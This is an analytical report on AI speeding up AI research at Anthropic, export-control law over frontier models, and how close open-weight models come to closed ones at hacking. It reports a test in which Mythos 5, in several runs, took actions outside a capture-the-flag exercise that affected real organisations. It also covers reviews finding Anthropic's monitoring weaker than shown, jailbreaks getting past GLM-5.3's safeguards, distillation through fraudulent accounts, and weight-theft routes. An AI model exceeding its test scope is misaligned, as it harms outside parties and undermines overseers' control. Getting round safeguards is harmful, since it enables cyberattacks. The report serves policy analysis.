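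METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews to assess how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

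This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that research can run without people. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and models may improve more slowly at work that is harder to grade.

Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up AI research. That explanation is reasonable, and it is also a good reason for a regulator to see the evidence privately.

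The exact figure matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of progress as a warning sign. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks they have now crossed it. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company is above or below two.

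### Can the developer keep control?

METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the findings in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great damage. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and its training of the models' behaviour.

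They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's internal report rather than their own tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The review is more credible because Anthropic let such criticism appear, though a company with the same rights might behave differently when the findings are worse.

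The conclusion is worrying because automated research erodes the capability limits that METR relied on. If models are safe mainly because they are not very capable, a developer that doubles its rate of progress has less time to find a better reason to consider them safe.

There is already some evidence that models exceed their instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a capture-the-flag test that AISI ran on Mythos 5. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. This falls far short of a model permanently escaping human control, but it happened while specialists were running the test, and they presumably watch models more closely than many users do.

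### Banning recursive self-improvement

Brinsa writes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. Representative Casar wants the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement. Some people see the pause on code-breaking as a precedent. Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Evan Miyazono as saying he will believe Washington understands the danger when it requires clearances for all research into making AI more capable.

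Limits on code-breaking are a weaker precedent for limits on automated AI research than they appear. Companies can stop studying encryption and stay in business, but their business depends on improving AI. Code-breaking is also easier to recognise than automated AI research, because a model can help build its successor just by fixing a bug in a training program. A law that banned such help would ban much of how the leading companies now write software.

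A narrower law could require a person to approve each large training run, or forbid developers to let AI agents design and start one on their own. Inspectors could check approvals and computer records, but the approvals provide little protection if the person accepts everything a model proposes. Limiting the speed of research would address the danger more directly, but Anthropic and METR's difficulty measuring a twofold speedup suggests that such a limit would be very hard to enforce.

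### When the danger is inside the company

Automated research need not involve any export, because an American company can run it entirely in its own data centre with a model it never sells. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic covered an unreleased system, Model 2, as well as Mythos 5. It also argued that models with harmful tendencies were less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own use.

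If that is right, a rule that cuts off foreign customers would leave most of this danger in place. It could slightly increase the danger, because the company could use the spare chips for more research. The deemed export rule might keep some foreign employees away from a model, but their American colleagues could still use it to build the next one. Chip controls can slow research in other countries, but not in the United States.

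Rules for the developer itself fit the problem better. California already requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A stronger law could require developers to report when a new internal model speeds up research, limit what its agents may do unsupervised, and record what those agents do.

Outside inspection is also possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only because the companies cooperated. A law could give inspectors access to evidence that a developer would prefer to hide, and could stop the developer from vetoing their conclusions.

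## Can export law reach a model and access to it?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against two models Anthropic was selling, and no court has decided whether it had the power to do so. The department's letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is the statute behind BIS's export regulations, and a BIS rule about foreign military intelligence. Both apply only to exports of items the law covers. The government therefore has to show that a model is such an item and that someone who uses it over the internet has received an export.

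### The two grounds

The first ground, section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, requires the president to run an interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Commerce must then control them. It can start with interim controls, such as informing a company that it needs a licence, so the section seems well suited to an is-informed letter.

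But Commerce can use this power only for technologies that officials have identified through the interagency process, which must include a public comment period. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the law did not require an interagency review for the June controls, a claim that is hard to reconcile with this requirement. In 2018 BIS asked for comments on AI as one of 14 broad categories of technology, but asking about AI in general does not amount to identifying models that can hack.

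Kessler's answer makes more sense for the second ground, section 744.22 of the export regulations. This rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending any item covered by the regulations to military-intelligence users, such as Russia's GRU, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can also impose the requirement by letter if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to these users. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk.

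### The statute's three criteria

Under section 4817, officials identifying a technology must consider three factors: its development in foreign countries, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. The statute does not explicitly require a technology to satisfy all three.

For models that can hack, the assessment of foreign development changes every few months because open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones. A control on the newest closed model restricts something most foreigners do not yet have, but they probably already have the equivalent of last year's model.

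A drawback of broad controls is that they could hurt American AI development. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights could keep some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the problems the government wants fixed. Over time, it would also make it harder for American companies to hire talented people from abroad.

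The three criteria give BIS a much stronger case for controlling the weights of the most capable closed models than for banning foreign customers. Developers already guard their weights, so a licence requirement reinforces something they want to do anyway. Access is harder to limit by nationality, because a foreign intelligence officer can use a stolen password or an American's account.

### Is a model "technology"?

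The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A model's weights plausibly fit this definition, because they are information and nobody can run the model without them. BIS took this view in the AI Diffusion Rule, which classified weights as 4E091, where E stands for technology.

The June letter, however, named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and the "Claude Fable 5 Model". According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also did not identify the item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before large language models existed.

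A court might read "model" to mean the weights and the software that runs them, which would solve this problem for the government. But it would then have to explain how customers receive an export when the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

Rozenshtein suggests that a model's outputs might count as technology instead. The regulations already cover some equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks, and a model's answer could contain information necessary to use them. An answer also clearly reaches the customer. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter did not mention outputs, and that answers the model has not yet written are at most potential technology. Even if the theory is right, it supports a rule against giving foreigners working exploit code, but does not explain why they can't use Fable 5 for unrelated work such as checking a floor plan.

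### Is answering a request an export?

For years BIS treated rented computing power as outside the export regulations, as in its advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014. In a 2011 opinion, it said that cloud companies did not need deemed export licences for the foreign staff who maintained their systems. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, these and similar opinions allowed a company to let foreigners use software on an American server, provided they could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. The three opinions were still on BIS's website when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic.

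The deemed export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. As Harvard Law Review points out, a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, source code or design.

The government's best reply is probably that distillation lets customers extract the technology little by little through a model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

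The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. That reconstruction is possible with a lot of work, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary customers, who are not trying to copy anything, but weaker for a competitor that sends millions of requests to build its own model. BIS could reasonably treat that competitor differently.

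BIS can revise an advisory opinion. But the new interpretation would be easier to defend if BIS published it, since thousands of companies have relied on the old one when selling cloud services.

In its November 2026 chip rule, BIS restricted remote computing by requiring a licence for the chips in the data centre, so it did not have to call every use of a chip an export. Morrison Foerster call "contestable" some of what BIS said in the rule about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements, so the agency may be moving away from its old position. But a licence requirement for exported chips does not cover a model running on American chips in Virginia.

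### Can a rule about a few countries support a worldwide ban?

Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, but the June order applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls this use of the rule "without precedent".

The government can argue that a customer in Canada might pass access to Russian military intelligence. The rule mentions diversion, so BIS does not have to limit its is-informed letters to direct exports to Russia or China. It used them this way when it required Nvidia to get licences for advanced chips bound for some countries in the Middle East.

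But the rule lets BIS require a licence for "specific" exports, and a requirement covering all transfers to all foreigners does not seem specific. The argument is weakest for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company knows by name and can supervise. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

Section 4817 is a better basis for a worldwide control because Congress did not limit it to particular countries. But Commerce must consider likely end uses, end users and existing restrictions on particular countries when it decides how strict a control should be. A licence requirement for every country might be lawful, but officials would need to justify applying the same requirement to Canada as to Russia.

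Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that Americans may need a licence to support certain foreign activities even when they export nothing. These activities include assisting the military-intelligence users that section 744.22 covers. BIS could have used this narrower power to stop Anthropic from serving suspected intelligence users, without claiming that every answer from a model is an export.

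### Published weights

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes publicly available technology and software, but only if the publisher does not restrict further distribution. Posting a file on a public website without such a restriction is enough to qualify. Once a developer has published a model's weights this way, people can generally send them abroad without a licence.

According to the Harvard Law Review, this exclusion might have given Anthropic "a plausible out", because widely disseminated software can fall outside the regulations. The argument looks weak because Anthropic never published Fable 5's weights, but it becomes stronger if the government insists that access releases the model's technology, since Anthropic was offering that access to anyone who would pay. The government could answer that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to copy the model. The argument fails for Mythos 5,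 because only approved organisations could use it.

BIS wrote the exclusion and can narrow it. In 2020 it began to require licences for certain files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use to make the frame or receiver of a gun, even when the files are on the public internet. It could write a similar exception for the weights of models with specified hacking abilities. The exception would be of little use once thousands of people had downloaded the weights, so BIS would need to apply it before publication. Developers would then need permission to publish, which raises a constitutional problem.

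### Code as speech

The leading case on whether people need government permission to publish software began in 1995. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department classed encryption as a munition and told him he needed a licence.

Bernstein sued and won in a federal district court in 1996. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed with him in May 1999, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people ask the government for permission before they speak. They found the scheme unlawful because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate court review.

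The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never produced a decision, so *Bernstein* does not bind any court today.

The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Programmers don't read billions of numbers to learn each other's ideas, as they do with source code. A researcher could reply that scientists in this field share results by publishing weights, and that others learn a great deal by studying them. Even if a court accepted this, it might still uphold a restriction aimed at what the weights do. In 2001 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, treated a program for copying DVDs as speech but allowed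 a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did.

Model outputs have better First Amendment protection than weights. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably covers text that people create with a model, although the model itself has no speech rights. A rule that cuts off access therefore affects users' speech more directly than a rule on exporting weights. Foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke the First Amendment, but foreigners living in the United States can, and the June order covered both groups.

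Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing scheme for releasing models if it has proper procedural safeguards and Congress has clearly authorised it. The June order is a poor example of such a scheme because Commerce gave Anthropic no published standard to meet and set no deadline for its own licence decision. The *Bernstein* panel found much the same faults in the encryption rules.

### The lawsuit that ended too soon

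On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

Congress has exempted BIS's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A customer challenging an order in court therefore has to argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the order was unreasonable or badly explained.

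Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from many restrictions so that people can exchange books, films and other works across borders. Harvard Law Review finds this arguable. If Legion is right, the June order has a serious problem, because Congress barred Commerce from using section 4817 to control anything the protection covers.

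No judge ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic's customers abroad regained access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that until policymakers set clear rules, every company that builds on American AI could lose access just as suddenly. If Commerce brings the controls back, another customer may be able to sue. But a court would have to act very quickly to decide the case if the controls lasted only eighteen days.

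### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the dispute over access with a new law. The House approved the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control, alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country.

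As Freshfields explain, the bill applies when a foreign person uses a network to access an item physically located elsewhere. BIS would first have to determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would then decide which items, countries and users to cover.

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The Senate had not voted on it by 30 July, and there is no sign that it has become law since. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, criticises the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. This matters because a bill written for companies that rent out chips might not cover a company that sells answers from a finished model.

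Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this authority now, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. McCormick's office said only, in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), that the current statute does not "explicitly" address remote access.

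### A published entry for dangerous models

BIS could give a control a firmer legal basis by using its temporary 0Y521 series. In January 2020 it used the series to control software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images. The entry covered only software with four technical features, including an interface for selecting examples of an object, such as a vehicle, and the ability to find more of them automatically. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The rule took effect at once and BIS took public comments afterwards, so it can publish a rule quickly.

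An entry in this series expires after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. The one-year limit suits AI because an exceptional model may be ordinary a year later.

An entry for models that can hack might work like this:

- It would cover the weights of closed models, which have the best claim to be technology.
- It would describe the ability in public, for example taking over a defended corporate network in at least half of 100 attempts, with safeguards off and a spending limit of $500 per attempt. The test network could stay secret.
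- It would require licences for arms-embargoed countries and places with a high risk of diversion, with exceptions for the foreign staff of companies that protect the weights well.
- It would give BIS a deadline for deciding on each application.

Developers could then test their own models to estimate whether the rule covered them. The rule would be harder to apply than the one for satellite software, because an exporter can see whether a program has a particular interface but has to run expensive experiments to measure how well a model can hack.

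This control would matter mainly when a developer wanted to send weights to a data centre abroad. It would not stop foreigners from using a model on an American server unless Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act or BIS successfully reinterpreted "export" to include remote access. With both this control and power over remote access, BIS could require licences for foreign access to a version without safeguards, such as Mythos 5, but not to the public version.

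### The same model in Europe and Britain

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 defines an export more broadly in one respect, because it includes making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the EU. A company that let a customer in Brazil download weights from a server in Ireland would clearly be exporting them. It is less clear whether the company exports anything by letting the customer send prompts, because the customer can use the model without obtaining a copy.

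However, most of the regulation's licence requirements apply to items on a common list, which had no entry for general-purpose AI models when the EU updated it in 2025. The list covers some tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software", so an attack tool written by a model might need a licence even if the model did not. National authorities can also require a licence for unlisted items in some circumstances, such as when the items might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military uses in a country under an arms embargo. A member state can also control unlisted items for reasons of public security.

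Britain kept a similar system after leaving the EU and can add entries to its own list, as it did in 2024 for some quantum computers and semiconductor technology. Both systems generally exempt software and technology in the public domain, so they would usually not cover published weights either.

Neither system has a general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. If Anthropic were a French or British company, its government could restrict sending the weights to China but would have no ordinary export power to stop a Canadian engineer in Paris or London from using the model at work.

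## Does a restriction hold when others have similar models?

A licence requirement achieves little if foreigners can get the same thing elsewhere. Under a procedure in the US export regulations, BIS checks whether buyers can get an item of comparable quality outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. For a machine tool, officials might have to estimate how many a German factory can produce, but an open-weight model can be copied without limit, so for AI the assessment depends almost entirely on quality. The leading open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, and government testers in Britain and the United States have begun to measure how good they are at hacking.

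### Kimi K3 against the closed models

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. The testers asked Kimi K3 to write exploits for 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. They also gave it ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company.

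| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The closed models' ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder. Full code execution, the most serious result of an exploit, lets an attacker run any command on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it but still scored 32 per cent, because the benchmark gives credit for earlier stages, such as crashing the program. The best open-weight model before it, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 per cent.

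The exploit results are the better evidence of a gap. Kimi K3 failed 41 times in a row to achieve full code execution, which would be very unlikely if it could do so on more than about 9 per cent of such flaws. One success in ten runs is much weaker evidence, because its 95 per cent confidence interval goes up to 45 per cent and overlaps with the interval for six successes in ten.

For an attacker, though, the practical gap was smaller than the gap in the table. The American models were tested without the safeguards that customers face, while anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 got the same model that scored 32 per cent.

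By BIS's criteria, foreigners could not get a comparable hacking model in July, so a control on the best closed models would still have denied them a capability they lacked.

### How many months behind?

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own test results. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78 per cent for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test of developing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

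*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic after the model's release, found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look reckless, but other testers were also impressed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-6 Astra, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

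Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. It had planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that researchers examined, remembering the original code had helped the model. The model might do worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen.

Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is the first report of an open-weight model reaching that level on AISI's simulated networks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42. These are too few attempts to say which model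 is better. Both models failed on Zero Energy, the network that OpenAI's Astra models had taken over.

If the Commerce Department had never lifted its June order on Mythos 5, foreigners would still have been able to download a model with the same level of hacking ability about five months later.

Estimates of the general lag depend on what the researchers compare:

- AISI's July estimate for cyber tasks, four to seven months, was down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
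- GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index of cyber benchmarks, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI.
- CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June, about as good at hacking as a closed model from February but only as capable overall as one from the previous December.
- On general ability, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.
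- Chinese models, open and closed, have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to another Epoch AI dataset.

A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concludes that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Most of these estimates are close enough to six months that the committees are right to warn against relying on a lead of that length. But AISI's December results suggest that the gap has broadly held since July. The capabilities people can download after that delay have changed more. Both the leading models and those following them can now complete a simulated attack on a company, which neither could do in 2025.

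### How followers catch up

Chinese developers are catching up partly through ordinary research. They employ skilled engineers, read the same papers as everyone else and have improved their own training methods. They can also gain capabilities from American models by training on the models' answers or stealing their weights.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, takes a very large number of requests. American companies close accounts they catch doing this, so a developer needs many accounts that look unrelated. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's report, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers.

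Distillation works only for abilities that the original model will demonstrate. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits, since a model with working safeguards refuses to write them and so provides few examples to learn from. That is plausible, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did much better only a few weeks later. Z.ai could not openly buy access to Mythos Preview, so it probably developed much of this skill itself. Developers can train a model to write exploits without using an American model, because a computer can automatically check whether each attempt works.

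Arguments about foreign availability tend to overlook that restricting access can slow copying. Chinese models lag partly because of controls. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could put them as much as nine months behind. But a ban on foreign customers is a weak defence against people who already use false identities. Developers would do better to look for patterns of requests that suggest copying, whatever nationality the account holder claims.

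Theft is worse than distillation because the thief gets the whole model at once, without the classifiers that screen requests on the developer's servers. The thief can also train the refusals out of it. In 2024, researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to attack the systems that hold a model's weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware.

A file of one terabyte contains 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, it would take:

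8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours

If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to a million bits a second, the same theft would take 93 days, which would give security staff much longer to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Giving copies to approved users is risky for the same reason. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with researchers who had applied for them, and someone posted a copy on a public file-sharing network within about a week. Anthropic keeps Mythos 5's weights and lets approved organisations use the model remotely, so a dishonest user can misuse the model but doesn't have a copy of the weights to post.

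### Encryption, fast computers and intrusion software

The United States has tried before to control digital technology that foreigners could also make.

In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export ordinary software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits, but usually not longer ones. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners a 40-bit version. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, using computers he could access at work. The US government raised the limit to 56 bits, at first only for companies that agreed to develop a way for officials to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days.

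Foreign companies were meanwhile selling encryption that American companies could not export. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. In January 2000, while Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit was still unresolved, the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a review.

The controls probably slowed the adoption of strong encryption during the 1990s, which helped American intelligence agencies listen in. They also left people less secure for much longer. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them. A rule that forced developers to sell foreigners a less secure product would resemble the encryption controls more closely than the June order did, but the order and the controls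 both took protection away from people the government had no quarrel with.

The threshold for computers was speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 an American company could sell a civilian buyer in China or Russia a machine rated at up to 7,000 without an individual licence. The government raised the limit to 12,300 in 1999, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years. Ordinary business machines kept reaching the old limits, and a buyer could connect several slower computers to do the work of a fast one. In 2006 the government replaced the measure.

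A control can still work if its limit is raised repeatedly, because it can still cover the fastest machines at any given time. But the computer limits usually rose only after companies had complained that the old ones were absurd. A threshold for AI would need scheduled reviews every few months, since AI models' hacking ability improves much faster than computer chips did.

In December 2013 the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to restrict tools for creating and operating intrusion software, which secretly gets past a computer's defences. The restriction had no numerical threshold. The countries were targeting companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but security researchers use similar tools to test their clients' networks.

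When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, security companies objected that their staff might need a licence to discuss a flaw with a colleague abroad. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the new rules. BIS dropped its proposal and reopened talks with the other countries. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed the Amazon report on Fable 5, advised the American delegation. In 2017 the countries exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The US rule took effect in March 2022, with a further exception for much legitimate security work.

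The narrower definition was an improvement, and a rule on AI models could exempt the same activities from the start. But the process took more than eight years, far longer than any model stays at the frontier. China has also never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, so an agreement among its members would not cover the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

### What allies and American companies lose

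Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without warning or any contractual remedy. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the government took the best tool from defenders just as attackers got a good one for free. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within four days of the order.

The loss also affects Americans, because much of the world uses the same software. If an engineer in Germany finds a flaw in Linux and reports it, hospitals in Texas can install the patch too. Keeping Germans away from the best model means fewer people look for such flaws, and it leaves American companies with less secure foreign suppliers.

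Allies could try to build their own models, an idea known as sovereign AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of countries would keep up with the leaders. Two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier systems, and the cost of building a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a frontier model in three years would cost between 8 and 43 times as much as one today, so a government that budgets for today's price would be far behind by the time it finishes.

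Running an existing model is much more realistic. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory:

2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (8 × 10<sup>10</sup>) = 35 chips

A system in real use needs more chips to handle requests, but most governments and many companies could afford them, and the US government could not then switch the model off.

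Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one part of a strategy that also includes negotiated guarantees of access to American models, shared regional computing and better basic security. But they warn that relying on open-weight models is politically riskier than many people assume. The best ones are Chinese, and the House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Some developers' new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. An ally can keep using a model it has downloaded but may not be able to get newer ones.

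A guarantee from the United States would probably help allies more than a national model. It could name the hospitals, utilities and security agencies that would keep access during an emergency, and require notice before anyone else loses access. The June letters gave allies no such guarantee, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American.

It is harder to estimate lost sales. During the eighteen days of the June order, Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI, so some of the money presumably stayed in the United States. A control on every leading American model would push foreign customers towards Chinese ones, and these are already much cheaper. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

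| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

Export controls did not create this difference. American companies are adopting Chinese models too, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and Williams (2026) writes in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to the cheaper alternative. But companies that charge more have to offer more, such as better performance and reliable service. If a government can switch off their products overnight, the service looks less reliable, even to customers who never lose access.

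### Which abilities need the best model?

A restriction on frontier models works best for abilities that only those models have, and much of hacking is no longer one of them. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that independent tests found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Mythos at finding particular kinds of flaws in code. Criminals can also use weaker models to break into poorly protected networks. Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions were breached in late September and early October, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had done worse than GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests.

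Open-weight models also let criminals build their own tools privately instead of buying stolen accounts and jailbreaks. However, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen by June was not very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use models on a large scale. Better models will probably reduce the skill they need.

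In the spring, only leading closed models could write complete exploits for well-protected software. By August, GLM-5.3 could too, though by Z.ai's figures it was still well behind Mythos 5. Taking over a network like Zero Energy still seems to require an Astra model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could do the same between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's leading closed models in 2027.

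Persuasion needs the best model least, since researchers in 2025 made a small free model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one.

There is much less evidence on biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Open-weight models have overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability, so people can probably get at least as much help from a model they download as the novices in the Boston laboratory trial received. That trial could not establish whether the help made much difference. An expert designing a new weapon might benefit only from a much better model, which would make early restriction more useful, but nobody has published a test that settles this.

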